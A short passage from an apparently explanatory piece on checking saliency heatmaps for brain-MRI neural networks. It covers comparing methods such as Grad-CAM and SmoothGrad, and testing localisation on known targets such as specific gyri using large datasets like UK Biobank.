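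Comparing heatmap methods is quicker, but it is better at casting doubt on a claim than at confirming one. In the multiple sclerosis example, a researcher who tried only Grad-CAM, LRP and Guided Backpropagation would have found that they agreed. Rahman and colleagues mention a proposal to rely on regions that several methods share, but they still want expert evaluation before anyone draws conclusions. The comparison should include methods that work in different ways, such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, as well as Grad-CAM heatmaps from more than one layer.

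The remaining check is to test the method on a target with a known location. Before making a claim about a frontal gyrus, a researcher could train the same kind of network to predict that gyrus's corrected area or thickness and check whether the heatmap highlights it. This takes far more scans than most clinical studies have, so the test network would usually have to be trained on a large collection such as UK Biobank. The target should be the gyrus in question, because Grad-CAM's success on the pallidum did not indicate how well it would localise the putamen next to it.
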